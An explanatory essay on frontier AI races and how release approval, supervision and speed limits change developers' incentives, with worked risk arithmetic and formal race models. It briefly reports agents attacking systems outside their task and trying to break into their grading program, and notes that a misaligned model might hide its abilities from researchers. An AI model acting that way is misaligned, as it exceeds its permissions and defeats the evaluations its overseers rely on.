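# How government oversight of AI development changes the incentive to move fast

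## Why would a developer that fears AI hurry to build it?

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of its time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known in December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI were both founded by people who thought the technology might do enormous harm. OpenAI (2015) wrote in its founding announcement that it was hard to imagine how much damage human-level AI could do "if built or used incorrectly". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), lists risks that include people losing control of AI systems, attackers using them for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious disruption to the economy. Both companies nonetheless keep building more capable models quickly.

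Competition is a large part of the reason these developers give. Here, a "careful developer" is a frontier developer whose stated motive is to make the arrival of advanced AI safer, and a "careless rival" is a competitor that would take greater risks if it were ahead. People often disagree about which companies fit which description. The careful developer claims that if it held back, a careless rival would build advanced AI first.

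A law can restrain a company's rivals too, which the company's own promises cannot do. OpenAI and Anthropic both now ask for such laws. In September 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety requirements tied to what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). In November, Anthropic's CEO outlined a federal law that would also limit how fast AI may be used to improve AI (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

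### The argument and its premises

Written out in steps, the case for speed runs as follows.

1. Advanced AI is coming, whether or not any one developer builds it.
2. Whoever is in front has a large influence on how safe it turns out to be.
3. Some of the developers that might be in front are less careful than others.
4. A careful developer should therefore be in front.
5. Staying in front requires speed, so the careful developer should move fast.

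Anthropic's best-known statement of this reasoning is in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character and values the company wants its AI model, Claude, to have. In it, Askell and Carlsmith concede that Anthropic occupies "a peculiar position", since it builds a technology it considers potentially one of the most dangerous in history. They call this "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. The passage includes every step in the list except the last, because it gives a reason to be at the frontier but leaves open how fast a company must go to stay there.

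OpenAI's founders had reasoned in much the same way. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now its chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In its public announcement that December, OpenAI named no rival and said it was important to have a leading research institution that would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. In its 2018 charter, it added that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocating policy and safety would not be enough.

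In 2015, Altman was concerned about Google as a rival. A few years later, OpenAI had become such a rival itself. According to Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, Amodei left OpenAI because he feared that it did not take the dangers seriously enough, and he went on to co-found Anthropic. The same reasoning, which treats the race as inevitable, has thus added two competitors to it.

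That history bears on the premise that AI is coming anyway. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Karpf (2026) rejects this premise, writing that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable because regulation shapes what markets reward and punish. He and Anthropic may be talking about different things. The premise is much stronger as a claim about what one company can do than as a forecast. One company probably cannot prevent advanced AI by shutting down, which is all the argument needs while that company is deciding alone, but governments might still be able to prevent or delay it.

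Being in front can give a developer influence over safety through its research and its example. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety techniques work only on large models, so a team confined to weaker models would miss the most important problems. Amodei also describes a "race to the top" in which good practices spread as companies compete for staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and reports that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is one executive's recollection, and it shows the influence of being an attractive employer more than that of having the best model. Amodei notes that the effect still works, less powerfully, for a company that is not in the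 lead.

Money is a third link. Askell and Carlsmith write that commercial success is central to Anthropic's mission because it pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. By this reasoning, nearly anything that helps the business also helps safety. Because the company has a financial interest in that conclusion, Frazier advises some scepticism towards Amodei's policy views. Karpf points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive wrote about slowing down. A financial stake does not make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to check whether the conclusion favours more speed than the premises support.

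The premise about careless rivals is the hardest to test from outside, because nobody can observe what a company would do in a position it does not hold. Amodei's own account of 2026 also makes careful and careless developers look more alike. He describes an incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. He writes that similar but less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If careful developers have the same kinds of accidents, putting one of them in front improves safety less than the argument assumes, though it may still help.

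### At the frontier, first, or as fast as possible

"In front" can mean several things. A developer is at the frontier if its models are about as capable as the best. It is first if it reaches some level of capability before anyone else. It goes as fast as possible if it spends all the time it can on making models more capable. People often defend the modest aim of being at the frontier and then act on a more demanding one.

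The research reason justifies being at the frontier but not leading it, because a safety team can study near-best models well from second or third place. Anthropic once acted accordingly. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, prioritized safety research over a public release, and began to release Claude only once the gap to the best public models had narrowed. The fear that a careless rival will build very powerful AI first is a reason to lead. The race to the top is a weaker reason, based on Amodei's view that it works better for the leader. He adds that being ahead "also accelerates the field", a drawback that the five steps leave out.

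In its charter, OpenAI said it had to be on the cutting edge, but it feared a late race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building human-level AI before it did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Under that clause, OpenAI did not need to win as long as the winner was careful. Altman's (2026) restatement, *Our principles*, contains no such promise. He expects instead that developers, governments and international agencies will at times have to work together on serious safety problems before going further.

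Critics accuse Anthropic of drifting from the modest aim to the ambitious one. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes one critic's claim that the company's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that it would not push the frontier and would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and successors that it described as frontier models. It is hard to establish what the leaders said in private, but the company's position clearly changed, since by September 2026 Karpf could write that it was winning the race. Amodei denies that the strategy was ever to build safe AI faster than others could build unsafe AI, and he calls building too fast "reckless".

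Even the wish to be first only justifies going fast enough to stay ahead, and how fast that is depends on the developer's lead, meaning how much time it has over the next developer. If its rivals keep their pace, a careful developer with a six-month lead can spend up to six months on extra safety work and still be in front, while one with a six-week lead can spend up to six weeks. A developer needs to go as fast as possible to stay first only when its lead is close to nothing.

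### The race in December 2026

The length of a lead matters more than it used to because AI now helps to build AI. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, notes that some people use the term for any feedback from a model's abilities to the improvement of models, while others reserve it for feedback above a certain strength. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* sets a demanding standard, a system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help, and the company wrote in 2026 that "we are not there yet". Amodei used the looser sense when he wrote in September that the process was starting across the industry, so the two statements are compatible.

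Anthropic leads at the end of 2026, and the mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, describes OpenAI as its main competitor. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next models was a real sacrifice because American frontier developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. At OpenAI, AI agents did 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday by mid-August, Fortune (2026) reports. OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI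 agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, though they fail at three quarters of the complex coding tasks involved in running models. If AI doubles the pace of research, a three-month lead equals six months of progress at the old pace. The developer with the best model also has the best AI research assistant, so a lead that would once have shrunk may now grow.

It is uncertain whether leads compound in this way. Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck as the volume of code has grown, and OpenAI warns in *Research acceleration* (2026) that overall progress will probably not keep up with the figures on agents' work. OpenAI still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though it says rapid self-improvement is not necessarily something it should pursue. Even the possibility that leads compound is enough to make each month of waiting seem like a serious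 disadvantage to a developer.

### Three kinds of oversight

A government might oversee a model at three stages. First, the developer trains it on large amounts of compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. Staff then use it inside the company, increasingly to build the next model. Finally, the developer releases it to customers. Rules that sound equally strict can affect different stages.

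**Release approval** requires a developer to get permission from a government or its agent before releasing a model. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a version based on the Federal Aviation Administration, the American agency that certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. Unless the law also restricts training or internal use, the developer can continue both while it waits for approval.

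**Supervision** checks how a company develops AI, through audits, testing, reporting or resident inspectors, without limiting its speed. Amodei, for example, proposes embedding evaluators from an outside organisation such as METR in AI companies. They would have access much like an employee's, verify that the company kept its safety commitments, and report incidents, as bank supervisors sometimes do while working inside banks. Anthropic has begun this voluntarily, and Amodei wants governments to require it of other frontier developers. Embedded evaluators can see training and internal use long before release.

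**A speed limit** directly restricts how fast capabilities may advance. One example is Anthropic's waiting period, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes as a way to slow recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research aimed at improving future models. The wait restricts use inside the company, whereas a cap on research compute would also restrict training. Because the wait is unilateral restraint, rivals remain free to continue. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for a law, which would be a common rule binding every competing developer.

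If a government restrains every developer it can reach, a careful developer can no longer argue that slowing down would let a less careful one under the same law take the lead. The argument still applies to any developers abroad whom the law doesn't reach. Some motives for speed, such as profit or the hope of earlier cures, would also remain because they never depended on rivals.

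## Does the case for speed collapse without careless rivals?

One way to test how much the case for speed depends on rivals is to imagine them gone and see which reasons remain. Amodei came close to doing this at a World Economic Forum discussion in Davos in January 2026. He wished that human-level AI were five to ten years away, as Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, expected, but his own guess was nearer one or two. When the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, told him that he could just slow down, Amodei answered that he could not, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. Without them, he said, it would be a competition "between me and Demis", and he was very confident that the two of them could work that out. Hassabis agreed that a slightly slower pace might be good, but said it would take coordination.

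On that account, developers hurry mostly because of rivals. Simple arithmetic shows why rivals can make even a developer that cares only about safety hurry. But it leaves out several reasons developers give for speed that would apply even without rivals.

### A worked example

Suppose a careful developer and a careless rival are both trying to build a very powerful AI system, and each has a 50% chance of building it first. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if the careful developer is first and 30% if the rival is, so the total risk is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

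The careful developer now considers delaying by a month to do more safety work. The delay would cut its own risk by one percentage point, to 9%, but also cut its chance of being first by five points, to 45%. Although the developer's own system would be safer, total risk would rise slightly, from 20% to 0.45 × 9% + 0.55 × 30% = 20.55%.

| Situation | Careful developer's chance of being first | Its risk | Rival's risk | Total risk |
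|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither slows | 50% | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Careful developer slows alone | 45% | 9% | 30% | 20.55% |
| A rule slows both, and both become safer | 50% | 9% | 29% | 19% |
| A rule makes only the rival safer | 50% | 10% | 15% | 12.5% |
| The same rule, and the careful developer slows alone | 45% | 9% | 15% | 12.3% |

A rule that delays both developers by a month leaves their chances of winning unchanged, so safety work done in that month reduces risk with no offsetting loss. Even if the rival did no safety work and stayed at 30%, total risk would fall to 19.5%. A rule that halves the rival's risk does far more good in this example. It also changes the careful developer's best choice. Losing to a rival with a 15% risk is less dangerous than losing to one with a 30% risk, so a month's delay is now worth the lower chance of winning, even with no limit on the rival's speed.

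The general condition needs four quantities. Let *q* be the careful developer's chance of being first, *a* the amount by which a delay cuts its own risk, *b* the chance of being first that it loses by delaying, and *d* the gap between the rival's risk and its own before the delay. Slowing down alone reduces total risk if

*q* × *a* > *b* × (*d* + *a*).

The left side is the safety gained when the careful developer would have won anyway. The right side is the harm when the delay lets the rival win. In the original example, the left side is 0.5 points and the right side is 0.05 × 21 = 1.05 points, so the developer should keep going. With the safer rival, the right side falls to 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 points, so the developer should slow down. The answer changes when the gap is 9 points, which here means the rival's risk is 19%.

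Oversight can therefore weaken the case for racing in two ways. It can slow the rival, which shrinks *b*. If the rival has to wait as long as the careful developer does, *b* is zero and any safety gain justifies the wait. Oversight can also make the rival safer, which shrinks *d*. A government that cannot agree on a speed limit may still be able to do this by raising safety standards at the least careful company.

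The condition also depends heavily on how careful the developer thinks it is. If it is no safer than its rival, *d* is zero, and the condition reduces to *q* > *b*, which holds unless the delay would eliminate the developer's entire chance of winning. A developer that overestimates its own carefulness will conclude that it must race when it should slow down.

Unlike this example, formal race models let the rival respond. The example also counts only catastrophe, so a developer with no rivals would keep waiting as long as another month added any safety. No real company would do that, and its reasons for not waiting that long are the reasons for speed that remain without a race.

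### Earlier cures and prosperity

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. He says he feels the urgency personally because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right about the cures, delay would mean more deaths no matter how many companies are competing.

The most developed version of this argument is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Bostrom begins with a choice between launching it now and never launching it. Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and extend this to about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch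 kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Those limits come from comparing a launch with never launching, so they do not settle how long to wait. In Bostrom's later models, safety work can reduce the risk over time while people continue to die of other causes. It is usually best to launch at once if the initial risk is low, and to wait a few years if it is higher. The best wait is longest when safety research makes moderately slow progress, because a long wait is unnecessary if progress is fast and achieves little if progress is very slow.

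Bostrom's own figure for deaths from delay, 170,000 a day or about 5 million a month, can be compared with the worked example. One percentage point of extinction risk to all 8 billion people alive is 80 million expected deaths. Even if a successful system would have ended all death immediately, a month's delay that cut the risk by one point would prevent sixteen times as many expected deaths as it caused. By the same arithmetic, waiting stops being worthwhile when a month of safety work reduces the risk by less than about 0.06 points. Earlier benefits are therefore a good reason not to wait indefinitely, but a weak reason to skip safety work that still reduces the risk by more than that.

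A common rule does not weaken this reason for speed, and in one respect strengthens it. If only one developer waits, another may still deliver the cures, but not if the rule makes them all wait.

Bostrom deliberately considers only the interests of people who are alive now. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that this leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about, and that most people would not accept a large risk of extinction in exchange for a very long life. He also objects that Bostrom does not mention consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble. Bostrom himself shows why agreement would be difficult. People who are old or ill gain the most from an early launch, while young people have more time to wait.

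Who decides matters even without a race. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. Someone who controlled the only advanced AI project in the world might therefore move faster than the public would want. Government oversight would then have a purpose even without rivals.

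### Revenue that pays for safety research

Anthropic's constitution for Claude treats commercial success as a way to pay for research and gain influence. At Davos, Amodei said that more compute makes a model more capable, and that a more capable model earns much more. Anthropic's revenue grew roughly tenfold each year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in 2025. A slower schedule for new models would presumably slow revenue growth, even for a monopolist.

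Slowing down is commercially dangerous mostly because customers can switch to a rival's better model. A rule that applied to every company would remove much of that danger. Amodei wrote in September that if developers coordinated their pace, they would have time for safety work without giving up commercial advantage. Every company would still have to wait longer for the revenue that stronger models bring.

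Safety research probably does not need that money so urgently. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) reports figures from the company's S-1, the document that an American company files before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, and in the first half of 2026 it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent. A company in that position could pay its safety researchers through a delay of several months.

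Commitments to buy compute would keep pressure on developers to move fast even without a race. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash. A company that has promised to spend that much needs its revenue to keep growing quickly, so a government that imposed a long delay should expect developers to resist it.

### The "race to the top"

Amodei denied in November 2026 that "race to the top" means outrunning the developers of unsafe AI, though the phrase sounds like a reason to go fast. He says good practices can spread through competition for staff, and also when companies adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes or copy its practices to win the same customers. Detailed public accounts of the risks can also help society oversee the whole industry.

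None of this requires a company to be first, but Amodei admits to "a real tension" between the leader's greater influence and its tendency to speed up the whole field. Suppose, in the worked example, the careful developer's lead intensifies the race, so that both companies lose a month of safety work and each one's risk rises by one percentage point. Total risk rises from 20% to 21%. To offset this, the careful developer's influence would have to reduce the rival's risk by two points, because the rival's risk matters only in the half of cases where the rival wins.

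It is hard to establish whether Anthropic's influence is large enough. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that competition can improve safety, especially when customers complain about unreliable models, but objects that pressure to be safer does not ensure that every developer becomes safe enough. Meta published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. Leads between American developers now last a few months at most, so a practice that took 17 months to spread would arrive several generations of models too late.

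It is also unclear how much rivals have copied Anthropic. The blogger Dubach notes in *Two Anthropics* that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety frameworks with the same general structure as Anthropic's. Large companies facing similar regulatory pressure might have arrived at similar documents independently. He adds that rivals have less incentive to copy Anthropic as it becomes a stronger competitor for revenue and contracts. This second argument is less convincing, since companies often copy a competitor because it is successful.

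A rule that applies to every company greatly weakens this reason for leading, because a law can impose a good practice at once on even the company slowest to adopt it. The LessWrong post calls this "lifting up the floor" and argues that a race to the top needs it. A careful developer could still help by testing practices that governments later require. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and Amodei writes that a White House accord has since advocated similar steps across the industry. Setting such an example takes credibility and a place near the frontier, but not necessarily the best model.

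### Learning from more capable models

If some dangers appear only in powerful systems, researchers have to build powerful systems to study them. Amodei uses this argument to explain why he now favours slowing down but thought in 2023 that a pause "made little sense". Models then could not act coherently as agents or engage in significant deception. He writes that studying their alignment was like trying to understand human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

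He thinks the situation has reversed. Current models are a "gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong, and another year or two of work on them before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. This is an important concession, because his company long argued that it had to build strong models in order to study them. If researchers have not had time to learn what they can from today's models, that argument is no longer a reason to build the next one quickly.

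Bostrom gives a reason to hurry even without careless rivals. He expects safety research to receive a "windfall" once the final system exists, because researchers can then test the real thing and use its abilities in their own work. In his model, safety progress is very rapid for some weeks or months and still fast for about a year, and then the easier problems run out. It can therefore make sense to reach the necessary capability quickly and pause before deploying the system widely, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

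The plan depends on the developer being able to stop at the end. One that is only a few weeks ahead of a careless rival would face the strongest pressure to continue just when Bostrom wants it to wait. Bostrom notes that safety tests are valuable only if the people in charge let the results change their decisions. The tests may also mislead. Häggström points out that a misaligned system with enough awareness of its situation might hide its intentions or abilities from the researchers studying it.

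To the extent that this reason is sound, it doesn't depend on rivals. Whether it still applies under a common rule depends on what the rule restricts. A rule that requires approval before release leaves room for such study, while a cap on training compute may not. Bostrom's own plan would benefit from a common rule that took effect late and made everyone pause together.

### Compute that piles up during a delay

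The last reason is a fear that a delay would only postpone progress and then release it all at once. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, explains this with a hypothetical five-year worldwide ban on all progress in AI capabilities. Chips would keep improving during the ban, so when it ended, developers could immediately train models with far more compute than anyone had used before, and capabilities would advance extremely fast. People in the field call the unused capacity a "hardware overhang" or "compute overhang".

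This worry grows under a common rule, unlike the fear of losing to a rival. If one developer pauses, the others use the new chips and progress continues fairly smoothly, but a pause by all of them lets unused capacity build up everywhere.

The size of the jump would depend on what happens when training resumes. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simplified possibilities. Suppose the compute available for training doubles every year and a rule freezes the size of training runs for two years. In the first case, developers' next models use four times as much compute, and capabilities soon reach the level they would have reached without the freeze. In the second case, progress resumes at its old rate, and capabilities stay two years behind permanently. AI Impacts expects the actual outcome to fall between the two.

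Even a complete catch-up would not bring dangerous capabilities any sooner than if there had been no freeze. Researchers would have gained up to two years, although they would have spent them studying weaker models. Any harm has to come from how suddenly capabilities advance after the freeze. Bostrom worries that the world would miss the chance to learn from intermediate systems and adapt to them, and that explosive advances would be riskier than steady ones.

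The essay *Against “argument from overhang risk”* separates two claims that people tend to conflate. One is that a pause helps less than it appears to, because some of the delay is lost afterwards. The other is that a pause does more harm than good. The first is quite plausible. The second requires showing that the later jump would be dangerous enough to outweigh the time gained, not just that it would occur. Past experience also offers little support for the second claim. Heninger looked for overhang in other technologies and found none, though few technologies resemble AI closely enough to settle the matter.

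Governments can also design limits to reduce the jump. AI Impacts points out that much depends on whether limits end suddenly or governments lift them gradually. It also matters whether a rule limits the use of chips or their accumulation. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. In this model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of task length. A rule that slowed the growth of computing capacity would therefore slow progress while leaving fewer idle chips. Better algorithms are harder to restrict. By the paper's estimate, algorithmic progress is worth about a 3.5-fold increase in compute every year. If it continued at that rate during a two-year freeze, it would contribute a factor of twelve, three times as much as the chips in the example.

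This fear is in some tension with the fear of falling behind, because the strongest versions of the two rest on different assumptions about how AI progress works. If developers catch up quickly after a pause, a careful developer that pauses alone should also be able to regain much of its position. If the pause sets it back permanently, there is less stored progress to worry about. The two fears are compatible if a rival reaches a decisive capability during the pause, or if customers and staff leave for good.

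### Is the fear of rivals an excuse?

Without careless rivals, companies would still have profit and ambition as reasons to move fast, and several critics think these explain the speed better than safety does. Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is sincere but that it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". He argues that the proposals in Amodei's September essay all benefit Anthropic. In a newsletter on the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) added that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned. Häggström also suspects motivated reasoning, though he thinks glory and ambition drive it more than money does. Reason's *AI executives want international regulation. They could just slow down themselves* (2026) criticizes executives for seeking regulation when they could slow down voluntarily.

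The timing of some of Anthropic's statements has encouraged this suspicion. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if the company's global peers agreed to it and someone could enforce the agreement. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public days earlier, and that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous.

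Critics can also point to Anthropic's S-1. Mowshowitz concludes from it that the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will go further in pacing only if the whole industry does. He also reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and reports its claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this. A company with no interest in safety could have written the same thing. Competition from the same rivals can justify speed on grounds of either safety or profit, so Anthropic's conduct during a race reveals little about which motive is stronger.

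Some facts count against the most cynical reading. Anthropic warned even prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, although Mowshowitz thinks the document plays down the danger. Outside shareholders also cannot simply vote for more speed. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty to balance their financial interests against the public benefit, a founders' company with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and a trust with no financial stake that can choose a majority of the board. These arrangements protect the founders' freedom to slow down, but they also make it harder for the founders to blame investors if they do not.

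Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. The two restraints it announced in November, a six-week delay and a 14-day wait, are more specific. Parekh reports that the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors do not seem to have considered the restraints a great sacrifice.

People at OpenAI have reasoned similarly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman saying in July that developers "may have to pace" their work to give society time to prepare. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, went further, saying that survival required coordination to slow the race. These statements fit the view that many insiders would accept a slower pace if others had to accept it too, but that does not necessarily mean they would agree on an actual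 law. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, but by December, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception for his proposals outside Anthropic.

Anthropic's support for a common rule is weaker evidence of its motives than it seems, because the company is in the lead and a rule that slowed everyone equally would tend to keep it there. Support for a rule that might end its lead, such as one that made the developer with the most capable model wait longer, would be stronger evidence.

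The critics' charge casts doubt on one input to the arithmetic, the gap between a developer's own risk and its rival's, but does not refute the arithmetic itself. A developer that puts the gap at 20 points will conclude from the worked example that it should keep going, while one that puts it at 8 points will conclude that it should slow down. Developers now make that estimate themselves, and each has a financial interest in a large number. An inspector with access to both companies could make a more trustworthy estimate.

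## What do formal models say makes developers go fast?

Economists and philosophers have built models of AI races in which each developer chooses its speed or safety and responds to the others. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer can do better by changing only its own. Their results conflict on some practical questions, such as whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. The results depend heavily on whether the modeller assumes that the danger comes from the winner, the least careful developer or all of them together.

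### The first model of an AI race

Much of this work starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so only the winner's precautions matter.

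A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, and one with *e* = 1 thinks another team's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ*. When *μ* is large, capability matters more than taking risks.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and that all *n* teams choose the same *s*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, which happens at

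*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose *s* = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and it is 80%. If two teams halve their enmity, they take every precaution and the risk disappears.

Enmity can come from distrust as well as hatred. A careful developer that expects a rival to misuse advanced AI gains less from the rival's success than from its own. In this model, it therefore cuts back on its own safety to win, and it cuts more when it trusts the rival less.

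Knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. For two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a chance of disaster of zero if no team knows any team's capability, even its own, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if every team knows both. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind takes risks to stay in front. Extra teams usually add to the danger too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many rivals.

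### The least careful developer sets the standard

A developer that finishes second might still cause a catastrophe. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) assumes that every developer ends up with a product and that any one developer could destroy them all. In the model, each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the product stronger but bring it closer to an unknown threshold, beyond which there is a catastrophe. One developer crossing the threshold is enough, so the risk depends only on the loosest restrictions anyone has chosen.

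All developers then end up with the same restrictions, even if they weigh the risks very differently. A developer with tighter restrictions than its loosest rival lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, because the rival has already set the level of risk. It does better by relaxing its restrictions to match the rival's. The common level depends only on the developer most willing to accept risk in order to win, because that developer has the most to gain from loosening its restrictions further.

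The resulting risk can be high even when the prize is small. Let *v* be the value of winning, on a scale where a catastrophe costs 1, and let *α* measure how strongly the competition favours the better product. If risk rises in proportion to looseness, the safest equilibrium with *N* developers has a risk of

1 / [1 + (*N*² / (*N* − 1)) × (1 + *v*/*N*) / (*α* × *v*)].

With two developers, *v* = 0.1 and *α* = 3, this is about 7%. It rises to 42% with *α* = 30, when a small advantage almost decides the contest, even though winning is worth only a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe. There is always a worse equilibrium too, in which every developer drops all restrictions.

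This model explains why a careful developer might behave just like a careless one, but it does not support the careful developer's case for being in front. If a careless rival in second place can still destroy everyone, overtaking it makes nobody safer unless the leader can then stop it or make it more careful. "Careless" here describes behaviour, whatever the motive. A developer convinced that humanity's future depends on its victory would value winning very highly, and might itself be the one that sets the level of caution for everyone.

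By the same logic, if a government restrained only the most reckless developer, the others would no longer need to match that developer, and all of them could settle at the level the next most reckless would choose.

### Fewer firms and shared constraints

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) treats speed and safety as competing uses of the same resources. In the model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Putting more resources into speed makes a firm more likely to be first but leaves less for safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes into speed and the existential risk rises.

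In Polborn's earlier model, by contrast, the risk is highest with two competitors and falls as more join, provided that the gain from winning is no greater than the loss from a catastrophe. With more competitors, a slightly stronger product is less likely to beat all the others, but a catastrophe is just as bad for each firm. With *v* = 0.1 and *α* = 30, the risk falls from 42% with two developers to 32% with five. Because the answer depends so heavily on the assumptions, these models are weak grounds for approving or blocking a merger between two of several developers. Their only shared result is that development is more dangerous with competition than with a single developer.

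Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that once the market exceeds a critical size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an account by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it joined the race, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". A company can therefore warn sincerely about a technology, expect to be worse off because of it, and still build it quickly.

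Such a company would want a rule that bound everyone. Bueno de Mesquita says firms may support regulation because shared constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for legislation, which fits this explanation.

Governments could also let firms merge, help them make binding commitments or enter the race themselves. If one firm can convincingly commit to caution, its rivals respond by slowing down. A government-sponsored project that puts safety ahead of speed can make private competitors more cautious. Limits on resources are less reliable. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, those firms may spend enough of the extra on safety to reduce the risk. In that case, a cap on compute could make development slower and more dangerous.

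### When can rivals slow down together?

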